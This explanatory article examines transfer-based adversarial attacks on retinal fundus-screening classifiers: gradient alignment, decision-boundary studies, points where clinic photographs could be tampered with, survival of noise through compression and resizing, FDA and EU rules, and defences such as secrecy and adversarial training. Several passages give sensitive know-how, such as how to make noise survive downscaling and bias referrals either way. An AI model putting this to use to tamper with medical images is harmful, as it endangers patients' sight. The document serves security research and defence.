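These results can't be applied directly to fundus photographs. The pattern contained dark specks that looked like cell nuclei, and Wang and colleagues think it transferred partly because every pathology model relies on nuclei to recognise tissue. A fundus photograph doesn't show individual nuclei. Retinal encoders may all rely on blood vessels, lesions or background texture in a similar way, but nobody has shown that an attacker can exploit this.

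*Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) contains the closest available test to an attack on RETFound. Researchers altered the background of fundus photographs while preserving the vessels, the areas next to them and the optic disc, and RETFound's accuracy fell substantially from 80.6%. Its predictions changed little when they instead used software to find lesions and paint over them, although the software may have missed some. RETFound is therefore sensitive to broad changes in the background, but these changes were not computed to fool it, and they provide little evidence about how it responds to faint noise.

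A direct test would be fairly easy, because the encoder and suitable photographs are public. One group could build several referral classifiers on RETFound, some with the encoder frozen and some with it fine-tuned, and another could attack them using only the public encoder and a head trained on different photographs. Including classifiers built on DINOv3 or FLAIR would show how much of the damage depended on sharing RETFound. The researchers would need to report accuracy before the attack, keep the adversarial noise near 2.5 grey levels, and compare its effect with that of random noise of the same strength.

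## Why similar models misread the same altered photographs

An alteration computed on one network also causes errors in another when both respond similarly to small changes in the same pixels. Even slight similarity can be enough, because a photograph contains so many pixels that the small effects can add up to a large one.

### From the surrogate's gradient to the target's loss

FGSM moves every number in the photograph by ε, up or down according to the sign of the surrogate's gradient. If the change is small, its effect on the target is roughly the sum of the effects of the separate pixel changes:

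ΔL ≈ ε · Σᵢ gᵢ · sign(hᵢ)

- ΔL is the change in the target's loss.
- gᵢ is the target's gradient for number i in the photograph.
- hᵢ is the surrogate's gradient for the same number.

The change raises the target's loss wherever the two gradients have the same sign and lowers it wherever the signs differ. In a white-box attack all the signs match, so the loss rises by ε · Σ|gᵢ|, the largest increase possible within the limit in this approximation.

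The four-pixel surrogate used earlier to explain FGSM had weights of 3, −2, 1 and −1. The table adds two possible targets that receive the same altered photograph of a diseased eye.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to the photograph | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 | +0.02 | |
| Surrogate's weights | 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 | −0.14 |
| Target A's weights | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 | −0.08 |
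| Target B's weights | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | +0.06 |

Target A's weights have the same signs as the surrogate's on three pixels, and its score falls by 0.08. A white-box attack would have lowered it by 0.12, so the transferred attack achieves two-thirds of the possible effect. Target B's weights have the same sign as the surrogate's only on pixel 1. Its score rises by 0.06, which makes a correct referral more likely.

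Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this relationship in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* for several ways of limiting the noise. If the limit applies to the noise's overall length (the square root of the sum of its squared changes), the share of the white-box effect that transfers equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. They call this cosine gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

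### Slight agreement over many pixels

Suppose that all 786,432 entries in the target's gradient are the same size and that the surrogate has the right sign for 51% of them. Matches then exceed mismatches by about 15,700, and the attack keeps 2% of its white-box effect. Random noise would typically produce a difference of about 887, and would be as likely to help the target as to harm it. The transferred noise is therefore nearly 18 times as strong as random noise, or about 89 times as strong if 55% of the signs are correct.

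Real gradient entries vary in size, and neighbouring ones are related, so these figures only illustrate the scale. They also don't show how much agreement an attacker needs, but a result from Ma and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Their white-box FGSM attack cut a retinal classifier's accuracy to about 1% with ε at 1/255. If they measured ε on the same pixel scale as Bortsova and colleagues, a transferred attack at ε = 0.02 would need to keep a fifth of its white-box effect to match that result. If all gradient entries were equal in size, 60% of their signs would have to match.

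Alignment between separately trained image classifiers can be very low. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports an average cosine of 0.185 among surrogates but only 0.024 between the surrogates and the black-box targets. Even 0.024 is well above chance, since the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.003 for a colour image 224 pixels square.

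There is also direct evidence that gradient alignment predicts transfer. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an experiment on several arrangements of a defence around a small classifier. Attacks transferred poorly between some arrangements, and the cosine between the arrangements' gradients predicted the differences in transfer almost perfectly.

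### Crossing the decision boundary

An attack can lower a photograph's score without changing the referral. Target A gives the original photograph a score of 0.90 and the altered one 0.82, which is still above the threshold, so the patient is still referred. To change the referral, the attack has to push the photograph across the target's decision boundary, the set of images that score exactly at the threshold.

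As the attacker strengthens the same noise, the surrogate's answer changes when ε passes about 0.014, but target A's changes only when ε passes 0.10. An attack with ε = 0.02 therefore changes the surrogate's answer but is far too weak to change target A's.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance between models' decision boundaries for classifiers of handwritten digits and Android malware. They started from a test example and moved in a straight line until one model's answer changed, then measured how far away a second model's boundary lay along the same line. They did this in three directions: towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest example of another class, and towards a random input that the first model put in another class.

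For most pairs of models and all three kinds of direction, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than to the data. Between two neural networks trained on digits, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. An attack that went about 20% further than it needed to fool the surrogate would therefore often fool the target too.

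Bortsova and colleagues use this finding to explain their results, but the retinal setting is much less favourable to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues allowed noise with a length of 5, which changes each pixel by about 46 grey levels when spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, compared with 2.5 in the main retinal experiments. The attacks on digits could go well past the surrogate's boundary, whereas faint noise on a retinal photograph may barely reach it.

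*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) offers some evidence from larger image classifiers. It plotted several networks' decision boundaries on a plane through one image and found that they lined up closely. But a plane shows only two of the many thousands of directions in which an image can change.

Average similarity between models is also a poor guide to whether an attack on any one photograph will transfer. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) points out that an adversarial example transfers only if the original and altered images lie on opposite sides of one of the target's decision boundaries. In deepfake experiments by Mamede and colleagues, a single surrogate using the more transferable of two attacks fooled a target on an average of 19.5% of images. The figure rose to 64.5% when they counted an image as vulnerable if any eligible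 surrogate fooled the target with either attack, even though they excluded surrogates with the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. Different surrogates therefore worked on different images, although an attacker who can't see the target's answers wouldn't know which to use.

### Two accurate models that don't share a weakness

Accurate models trained for the same task don't always have similar boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with two simple models that distinguished 3s from 7s. One was linear, and the other was quadratic, so it could also multiply pairs of pixels. More than 60% of attacks transferred between them.

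The researchers then added a hidden clue to every image by changing two pixels near the centre. The two pixels had opposite signs in the 3s and the same sign in the 7s. Neither pixel reveals the digit by itself, so the linear model could not use the clue, but the quadratic model could identify the digit by multiplying the two values. Each model was still easy to fool with the attack designed for it, but neither attack now worked on the other model.

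Attacks transfer only if the two models rely on some of the same features, and a surrogate that classifies the whole photograph may not share any with a system that detects individual lesions.

### Gradient size and the surrogate's loss surface

Demontis and colleagues identify three quantities that affect transfer, including alignment and the size of the target's gradients. When ε limits the change to each pixel, the relevant measure of gradient size is Σ|gᵢ|, which determines the greatest possible effect of those changes. In their experiments, penalising large weights during training gave the target smaller gradients and made it harder to fool.

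Gradient size is hard to compare between different kinds of model. If a developer doubled the weights and the threshold of a linear model, every gradient entry would double but every referral decision would stay the same. The size matters only in relation to how far the photographs lie from the boundary. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare gradient sizes only between models trained with the same learning algorithm.

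The remaining quantity is the variability of the surrogate's loss surface, which an attack searches for points of higher loss. Demontis and colleagues define it as the variance of the loss on a given image when the attacker retrains the surrogate on different samples from the same source. If the surface changes greatly from one sample to another, the attack may find a high point that exists only in that particular surrogate.

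They tested these ideas on handwritten 8s and 9s, among other data. They trained targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times, with a simpler and a more complex version of each kind of model. The simpler surrogates had more stable loss surfaces and generally produced attacks that transferred better. These surrogates worked almost as well when trained on only a fifth of the images. When a surrogate was more closely aligned with its target, the transferred attacks also tended to do a larger share of the damage that white-box attacks did. However, the models were small, and the neural networks had only two hidden layers of 50 units each, so the results may not carry over fully to a network such as DenseNet-121.

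Research on larger networks supports the point about stable surfaces. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) describes attacks that used a ResNet18 as the surrogate and a VGG16 as the target, both trained on small everyday images. The best surrogates were trained with methods that smooth the network's loss, and they outperformed surrogates trained the same way as the target. An attacker can also do some smoothing during the attack. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of over a hundred attacks, an iterative attack with momentum, which carries over part of the gradient from earlier steps, transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 on 37.4% of images. Adjusting the attack with gradients from slightly different versions of each image raised this to 57.3%.

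### How the attacker's knowledge affects alignment

Without the target's gradients, an attacker can't measure how closely their own model's gradients align with them. The attacker can still increase this alignment indirectly by matching the target's starting weights, training photographs or architecture.

Raghu and colleagues, who worked mainly with fundus photographs, measured how similar the internal responses of two trained ResNet-50 networks were. A score of 1 means the responses correspond perfectly.

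| Part of the network | Both started from the same ImageNet weights | Started from different random weights |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Block 1 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Block 2 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Block 3 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Block 4 | 0.31 | 0.28 |

Shared starting weights made the most difference in the earliest layers. This probably matters for attacks because the gradient passes back through those layers just before it reaches the pixels. Two networks with similar early filters may therefore produce gradients with similar fine patterns for the same photograph, even if their later layers differ. Raghu and colleagues did not test attacks, so this link is an inference.

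They also found that two randomly initialised networks resembled each other more in their upper layers than a randomly initialised network resembled a pretrained one. This fits the retinal result that randomly initialised surrogates did more damage to randomly initialised targets than pretrained surrogates did.

A surrogate's loss surface varies with the photographs used to train it, as Demontis and colleagues describe. Inception-v3 surrogates were much weaker when trained without the target's photographs, while DenseNet-121 surrogates hardly changed. Inception-v3's loss surface may therefore depend more on the particular training sample. But halving the new training set weakened DenseNet-121 surrogates more, so a fixed level of variability for each architecture can't explain both results.

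How a developer processes the training images can also matter. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports that networks with different architectures had highly similar gradients when both were trained on images altered in the same way, especially when the alteration combined pairs of images. Finlayson and colleagues used one such method, Mixup, for both their target and their surrogate. Mixup may have helped their attack, but Bortsova and colleagues got equally severe results without it between matching pretrained networks.

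Architecture affects alignment because it determines how a network combines neighbouring pixels and how the gradient travels back to them, but training can partly override this. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared which parts of an image different classifiers were sensitive to. Similarity was close to zero between ordinary classifiers but consistently positive between classifiers trained to resist attacks, even when their architectures differed. Attacks also transferred better between the classifiers trained to resist them.

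### Identical starting weights or retained features?

Bortsova and colleagues think shared pretraining makes two networks' decision boundaries more similar, either because the networks start from identical weights or because they keep features learned from ImageNet.

Identical starting weights could make two trained models similar even if those weights contained nothing useful. Raghu and colleagues found that large networks change little during training, especially in their lowest layers, even when they start from random weights. Two networks that start from the same random weights might therefore remain similar after training. Bortsova and colleagues add that pretrained networks finish learning sooner, which could also keep them closer to their common starting point.

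But identical starting weights can't be the whole cause, since shared pretraining also strengthened attacks between different architectures. The larger deepfake experiments support this. Mamede and colleagues estimated the effect of shared pretraining from 870 matched comparisons, 750 of them between different architectures. With the more transferable of their two attacks, shared pretraining raised the success rate by an average of 21.3 percentage points. The 120 comparisons within a single architecture could have contributed at most 14 of those points, even if shared pretraining had raised success from 0% to 100% in every one. The rest must have come from pairs that did not start with identical weights.

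Retained features are the more likely explanation for that part of the effect. Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks computed only on a public backbone came close to white-box performance against classifiers fine-tuned from it. But this result doesn't separate the two causes, because each target started from the exact weights the attacker used.

Identical starting weights may still strengthen the attack. In the retinal experiment, matching the architecture lowered the target's AUC by a further 0.24 when both networks were pretrained, but by only 0.11 when both were randomly initialised. The extra 0.13 could come from identical starting weights or from networks of the same design retaining the same ImageNet features.

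Two more experiments would help separate these causes. One would start the target and surrogate from the same random weights, so that they shared a starting point but no pretrained features. The other would train one architecture on ImageNet twice, from different random weights, then fine-tune one copy as the target and the other as the surrogate. Those two networks would share the same ImageNet training data but not the same pretrained weights.

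### Results that alignment doesn't explain

Neither cause explains the lymph-node results, where attacks transferred less well between pretrained networks than between randomly initialised ones. Features retained from pretraining might matter less on images so unlike those in ImageNet, which would explain why pretraining helped the attacker less, but not why it hindered the attacker.

Attacks can also work better in one direction than in the other, although the cosine between two gradients is the same both ways. Attacks computed on pretrained Inception-v3 models cut the AUC of pretrained DenseNet-121 targets to about 0.18, while attacks in the opposite direction left an AUC of about 0.30. The first-order formula allows for some difference because FGSM uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, while the effect on the target also depends on the size of the target's gradient. In the four-pixel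 example, an attack computed on target A lowers the original surrogate's score by 0.10, compared with 0.08 the other way round. Photographs may also lie closer to one network's decision boundary than to the other's. Neither explanation lets an attacker predict which direction will be stronger. Mamede and colleagues found no consistent advantage for transformers over convolutional networks as surrogates, or for one kind of pretraining over the other.

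The approximation also becomes less reliable as the noise grows, because the gradient at the original photograph becomes a poorer guide to how the target will respond. The approximation predicts that doubling ε will double the change in loss, but on retinal photographs FGSM attacks got no stronger above ε = 0.04, and between two Inception-v3 networks they got weaker.

No study of fundus photographs appears to have reported gradient alignment. The argument that it explains transfer between retinal classifiers therefore relies on AUCs and on measurements from other kinds of data. Because Bortsova and colleagues published their trained networks, researchers could calculate the alignment for each pair without training new ones. If pretrained networks with different architectures were no better aligned than randomly initialised ones, the first-order account would not explain the strongest evidence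 for retained features.

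## Whether such attacks could reach a screening programme

The transfer experiments show that faint noise can fool a retinal classifier whose weights are secret. To harm a real screening programme, an attacker also needs a way to get the altered photograph to the software and a reason to do so. People who already handle the photographs are best placed to do this, but they usually have simpler ways to cheat.

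### From the camera to the software

A photographer takes the picture with a fundus camera, and a computer in the clinic saves it as a file. The screening software may run in the clinic, or staff may upload the file to a company's servers, as they do with EyeArt. The clinic or hospital may also keep a copy in an image archive. Someone could interfere with the image at any of these points.

| Point of access | Who could get there | What they could do |
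|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | Anyone who works with the camera | Stick a pattern on the lens so that it affects every photograph |
| Clinic computer | Staff, or an intruder who controls the computer | Add noise to a chosen patient's file |
| Transfer to the software | An intruder on the network, or a contractor who runs it | Replace files on their way |
| Image archive | IT staff or an intruder | Alter photographs before the software or an auditor reads them |
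| Software company's servers | The company's staff or an intruder | Alter photographs, or simply change the results |

The lens is the only one of these points where the attacker doesn't have to touch a computer. Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who fixes an adversarial patch to the lens so that another company's software classifies every eye as diseased. The camera would then produce an unedited file, so a check for changes made after capture would not detect the attack.

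The experiment doesn't show that a patch stuck to the camera lens would work, because the researchers pasted their patches into the photographs digitally. Anything stuck to a lens is far out of focus, so the camera would record a blur instead of the sharp pattern the attacker computed. The attacker would need a pattern that still worked when blurred, and anyone who looked at the photographs might notice it.

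Computer access may be easier to get than it should be. Bortsova and colleagues cite a 2020 investigation that found more than 45 million medical images that anyone could open on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. They add that DICOM, the standard way to store and send medical images, was designed before cybersecurity was a concern and has serious security gaps. But an outsider who can read images on a server can't necessarily replace them, and an attack works only if the altered file arrives before the software reads it.

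### Who gains from a wrong answer

Finlayson and colleagues base their examples on American health care, where insurers often pay separately for each procedure. In one, an insurer has to pay for surgery whenever screening software confirms diabetic retinopathy. The insurer can't change that rule, but it can add noise to mildly positive photographs so that fewer patients qualify. The ophthalmologist who uses the patch wants more positive results because they mean more patients to treat.

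The insurer example has two weaknesses. The surgery is vitrectomy, which removes the gel inside the eye and is mainly for advanced disease, so few people with mildly positive photographs would need it. An insurer would more plausibly save money on specialist visits. Finlayson and colleagues also don't explain how the insurer would get the photographs before the software reads them. An insurer that runs the software itself could raise the referral threshold instead of computing noise.

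In a later article, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe other motives. A company testing a drug could add noise to images taken after treatment so that software reports an improvement. They add that a doctor might cheat for a patient's benefit, for example by wording a medical record to get a badly needed painkiller past an insurer's risk model. A doctor who disagreed with a retinal classifier could have a similar reason to alter a photograph.

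Borderline photographs would suit most of these attackers. When a referral depends on one small haemorrhage, experts may disagree about whether it is there, so an auditor could not be sure from the photograph that the software's answer was wrong. The attacker would also need less noise to change the answer if the software's original score was close to the referral threshold.

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to consider whether users have a motive to manipulate the output, and whether they could alter the input without anyone noticing. A private clinic that earns money from treating the patients it screens could meet both conditions. A photographer in a national programme, whose pay doesn't depend on the results, has much less reason to manipulate the output.

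### Cheaper ways to cheat

A clinic that wants more money can send a false bill without needing a surrogate model. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues describe "upcoding", billing for a more expensive service than the one delivered, as rampant in the United States. They put medical fraud as a whole at $250 billion. The 2018 paper mentions a Florida dermatologist who performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures before going to prison.

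If an insurer demands a photograph as proof, a dishonest clinic can submit one of somebody else's diseased eye. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expect fraud to escalate this way, and adversarial noise to become attractive only after insurers learn to catch swapped images. Swaps are fairly easy to catch in retinal screening because the retina is about as distinctive as a fingerprint. Software can compare a new photograph with the patient's earlier ones, or search for the same eye under another name. A photograph altered with faint noise would pass both checks because it still shows the right patient's retina.

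A dishonest employee could also leave the photograph alone and edit the result. That is easier, but anyone who reran the software on the stored photograph would find the mismatch. If the photograph were adversarial, a rerun would give the same wrong result, but this helps the attacker only where someone checks results that way. I think the simpler frauds are still the better choice for most people with access and a financial motive.

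### What the noise has to survive

Bortsova and colleagues assumed that the altered photograph goes straight into the network, but the clinic's computer or the screening software may round, compress, crop and shrink it first. Noise added at the clinic might have to survive all of these steps, though an attacker inside the software company's system might avoid them.

Rounding matters least. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a change of 2.5 grey levels becomes 2 or 3. But such a file could not store the half-level changes that may have been enough for Ma and colleagues' white-box attack.

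Compression can remove more of the attack. JPEG, a common photo format, divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It then rounds each pattern's strength to a multiple of a fixed step, which is usually larger for finer patterns. For example, if the step for one fine pattern is 20 and the attack raises its strength in an existing JPEG from 40 to 44, saving the file again at the same setting rounds it back to 40 and removes that part of the attack.

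Broad changes in brightness survive compression better than fine noise does. Cheng and colleagues' smooth exposure attack makes such changes, but it rarely fooled other networks.

The effect of resizing depends on what the attacker knows. Suppose a photograph is 2,048 pixels wide and the software shrinks it to 512 by averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels. An attacker who knows this can change all 16 pixels in a block in the same direction, so the noise passes through at full strength. If the changes are in random directions, they mostly cancel, and noise of 2.5 grey levels typically shrinks to about 0.6.

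An attacker can prepare for some of this processing by computing noise that works on many shifted and resized versions of the photograph, much as one of the attacks in Mamede and colleagues' deepfake experiments did. Processing therefore hinders the simple FGSM and PGD attacks used on retinal photographs more than it hinders attacks in general. Neither Bortsova and colleagues nor Finlayson and colleagues reported tests with compression or mismatched resizing, so their results probably overstate the damage the same noise would do if someone added it at the clinic.

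A quality check might not detect the noise, because software that tests for blur or poor lighting is unlikely to reject a photograph that looks almost unchanged, although the noise could affect the checking algorithm unpredictably. Cheng and colleagues' more effective attack tends to overexpose photographs, which makes them more likely to fail the check. If one fails, the attacker has to compute a new alteration for the retake. IDx-DR also uses four photographs per patient, so someone who wanted to hide disease would have to alter every photograph that showed it.

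The experiments also gave the attacker the true label, but many real attackers wouldn't need it. Setting y to 1 in the FGSM formula for every photograph lowers the score whether or not the eye is diseased. An insurer that wanted fewer referrals could do this, and a clinic that wanted more could set y to 0. Only an attacker who wants every answer to be wrong has to know which eyes are diseased.

### Hiding disease and inventing it

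The AUC after an attack combines missed disease and false alarms, which have very different consequences. In Singapore's programme, hiding grade 4 disease could make a patient wait a year for another photograph instead of a week for a specialist, and the patient might lose sight in that time. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment and some worry, but a specialist who examines the eye should find that it is healthy, unless the specialist is committing the fraud.

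In triage, human graders check only the images that the software flags, so they can correct false alarms but can't catch disease the software has missed. A grader who sees a healthy retina with faint noise will probably still call it healthy. In England, where people still do the grading, noise aimed at software would have no effect.

A large attack would be easier to notice than a small one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have referable disease and the software normally classifies every patient correctly. An attack that reversed every result, as the strongest ones nearly did in the laboratory, would raise the referral rate from 20% to 80%. An attack that hid all the disease would cut the rate to zero. Anyone who tracks referrals should notice either change. But an attacker who hid disease in ten chosen patients would lower the rate only to 19%, which could easily happen by chance.

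### Known incidents

In March 2019, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues wrote that cutting-edge adversarial attacks had "yet to be found in the health care context". AI screening has spread a great deal in the more than seven years since then. The retinal attacks described in the earlier sections were all laboratory experiments, not attacks on a service that was screening patients.

A lack of reported attacks would be only weak evidence that nobody had tried one, because a successful attack leaves a normal-looking photograph and a wrong result that resembles an ordinary error. Screening software misses some diseased patients without any attack, as IDx-DR did in its clinical trial, so a clinic would have little reason to suspect that sabotage had caused a few more misses.

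The attacks that have clearly harmed health care are cruder. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) cites WannaCry, ransomware that hit hospitals and medical devices around the world, and a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. An intruder who controls a hospital's computers can demand a ransom immediately, but altering retinal photographs brings no obvious payment.

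### What US regulators ask for

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity duties for "cyber devices", which broadly means medical devices with software that can connect to the internet. A company must plan for weaknesses discovered after sale, show reasonable assurance that the device is secure, and list its software components. The FDA's final 2026 guidance on cybersecurity covers medical devices in general, including these. It makes non-binding recommendations on threat modelling, security testing and the integrity of code and data.

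The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, lists "model evasion" among the risks that companies should consider. In model evasion, an attacker crafts or modifies an input so that a model misclassifies it. The FDA suggests training models on adversarial examples and checking that inputs fit expected patterns, but warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy.

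The FDA asks for at least two testing methods. In fuzz testing, the tester feeds malformed data to the software to see whether it fails. In penetration testing, security specialists try to break in. Fuzz testing would probably miss a transfer attack, because an adversarial photograph is a valid image file. Penetration testers might try such an attack, but the FDA doesn't specifically ask for a surrogate model or set a minimum accuracy under attack. A company could therefore carry out both tests without learning how its classifier responds to noise generated using a similar network.

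The FDA also recommends that companies describe their models in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent. That description would be very useful to a transfer attacker, but companies submit it to the agency and can leave trade secrets out of the public summary.

The draft was still unfinished in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that completing it was one of the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. Reviewers have already begun to ask more about AI security, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. The law firm's examples concern data management, poisoned training data and access to personal data, not altered inputs. Some questions were about devices that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port.

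### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, mentions adversarial examples by name. It requires high-risk systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to these inputs, which are designed to make a model err. Medical software counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it normally would for software that screens for retinopathy. The article sets no noise limit or minimum accuracy under attack.

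Its general security duty concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's weaknesses. That phrase fits a hacker better than Finlayson and colleagues' ophthalmologist, who is authorised to use the camera and the software. A developer who considered only outsiders could overlook authorised users, who have the easiest access to the photographs.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which came into force in July 2026, postponed them by a year to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU did this after companies and member states complained that technical standards for proving compliance weren't ready. In the meantime, developers still have to manage information-security risks under the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

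Some screening products may not have to meet the new requirements even in 2028. Cooley explains that a company can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Cooley gives a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and this could apply to software that a national screening service uses.

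## Secrecy, model design and defences

A transfer attack usually works best when the surrogate resembles the target, so a developer can try to make the target hard to copy. Bortsova and colleagues recommend this for systems that someone has the motive and opportunity to manipulate. They recommend it in addition to explicit defences, because every defence they knew of was only partly effective.

### What to withhold and what to publish

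They advise keeping the architecture and starting weights secret, along with the names of any public collections used for training and the details of patients, cameras and imaging protocols. They also suggest using fewer standard parts, for example by designing a custom network, starting it from random weights and relying more on private photographs. These changes make secrecy more useful, because hiding an architecture achieves little if it is one of the first that an attacker would try. They recommend such changes only if performance doesn't suffer significantly and development doesn't slow down much.

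Bortsova and colleagues exempt evaluation methods and data from secrecy, since hiding them would make it harder to ensure that the system is safe and accurate. But they advise a company that privately tests a closed product against attacks not to publish which attacks it tried or the settings it used. A hospital could then check the evidence for the product's ordinary accuracy but not for its security.

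### The case against secrecy

Details of a secret model can leak, and an outsider can often guess its architecture if it is a popular one, as Finlayson and colleagues pointed out. A company whose architecture leaks would have to train and validate a new classifier, which takes far longer than the few minutes needed to replace a leaked password. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* points out a similar weakness in hiding a defence. A private defence often follows a published method, so an attacker can practise on a public version of it.

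Secrecy also hinders outside testers, who need much the same information as an attacker to build a realistic surrogate. A company could keep most of the benefit of secrecy by giving the full design to a regulator or an independent laboratory in confidence and publishing the test results.

In the experiments by Bortsova and colleagues, giving up pretraining lowered the AUC on unaltered photographs from 0.94 to 0.86, which means the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 6% to 14%. The drop is larger with few training photographs, and may be much smaller for a company with an archive as large as the one Raghu and colleagues used.

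In return, the classifier resists attacks somewhat better. Against a surrogate with the same architecture and type of starting weights, random weights left an AUC of 0.44 instead of 0.00. A rough calculation shows when this would be worth the cost. If a share a of photographs is under attack, and the developer cares only about the average of the two AUCs, random weights break even when

0.08 × (1 − a) = 0.44 × a

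which gives a ≈ 0.15. Pretraining is the better choice on this measure unless attackers alter more than about 15% of all photographs. An AUC of 0.44 is also worse than guessing, so random weights would not make the classifier usable under this attack.

Using a smaller network might be an easier change. Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, compared networks of five sizes on chest X-rays, skin images and OCT scans. On unaltered OCT scans, a five-layer network was 96.3% accurate and a ResNet-50 was 95.2%. A white-box PGD attack reduced their accuracy to 78.4% and 36.1% respectively. The researchers recommend that teams without the means to defend a model choose the smallest one that performs adequately. They did not test fundus photographs or transfer attacks.

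### What an attacker gains from knowing about a defence

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much it helps attackers to know whether the target has been trained or modified to resist attacks. They ran nine transfer attacks on 181 classifiers of everyday images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended.

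They then treated the choice as a game in which the attacker's score is the percentage of images that the target gets wrong. These are the scores for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet:

| | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

If the defender announces its choice of target, the attacker picks the matching surrogate. The defender's best choice is then a defended target, against which the attacker scores 36.41. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing.

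If both choose without seeing the other's choice, the defender can do slightly better by choosing at random. If the defender uses an ordinary target with probability p, the attacker's expected score is 30.01 + 28.15p with an ordinary surrogate and 36.41 − 1.57p with a defended one. The two are equal at p ≈ 0.215, where both are 36.07. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Knowing the defender's choice therefore raises the attacker's score by 0.34 percentage points.

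The gain is small because a good attacker would already expect a defended target. An attacker who wrongly assumed that the target was ordinary would score only 30.01, and learning that it was defended would add 6.4 points. On CIFAR-10, the same mistake with the same attack would lower the score by nearly 14 points.

Revealing the defence helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the benefit was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can damage security, but the damage they measured is very small. Their model also doesn't let the defender announce a random policy. A developer could publish the probability of using each type of network without doing worse in this game, as long as the actual choice stayed secret.

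The same method can be applied to the starting weights of retinal classifiers, using the AUCs that Bortsova and colleagues measured when target and surrogate had the same architecture:

| | Pretrained target | Randomly initialised target |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained surrogate | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| Randomly initialised surrogate | 0.80 | 0.44 |

A developer who reveals the starting weights and cares only about performance under attack would choose random ones and get an AUC of 0.44. A developer who keeps them secret could choose random weights with a probability of about 81% and expect an AUC of about 0.51, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Secrecy helps more here than in the study by Fenaux and colleagues, but a classifier with an AUC of 0.51 is useless for screening. The four figures come from only a few trained networks.

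### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer trains the classifier on altered images with their correct labels. The aim is to find weights θ that keep the loss low even after the worst change an attacker could make:

minimise over θ: E[ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ], where no entry of δ exceeds ε

- δ is the noise added to photograph x, and the maximum is over all noise within the limit.
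- L is the loss and y the correct label.
- E is the average over the training photographs.

The training program uses an attack such as PGD to find harmful noise for the current network, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered photographs correctly. It has to keep recomputing the noise because adjusting the weights changes which noise does the most harm.

Lal, Rehman and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion*, tried a simpler version on retinopathy photographs. They started with 1,000 fundus photographs in three grades and flipped and rotated them to make 6,497 images. They then altered images using FGSM, DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and speckle noise, which randomly brightens and darkens pixels without using a gradient. They trained a DarkNet-53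 network on different mixtures of these images.

| Training images | Test images | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 100% |
| Original | FGSM | 0% |
| Original | Speckle noise | 10% |
| Original | DeepFool | 0% |
| Original and FGSM | Original and FGSM | 62% |
| Original and speckle noise | Original and speckle noise | 52% |
| Original and DeepFool | Original and DeepFool | 66% |
| All four kinds | All four kinds | 92% |

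The last four results include unaltered photographs, so they do not measure accuracy under attack alone. If a quarter of the images in the final test were originals, as in the training mixture, the network must have classified at least 89% of the altered ones correctly. That is much better than the undefended network, but only for these kinds of altered image.

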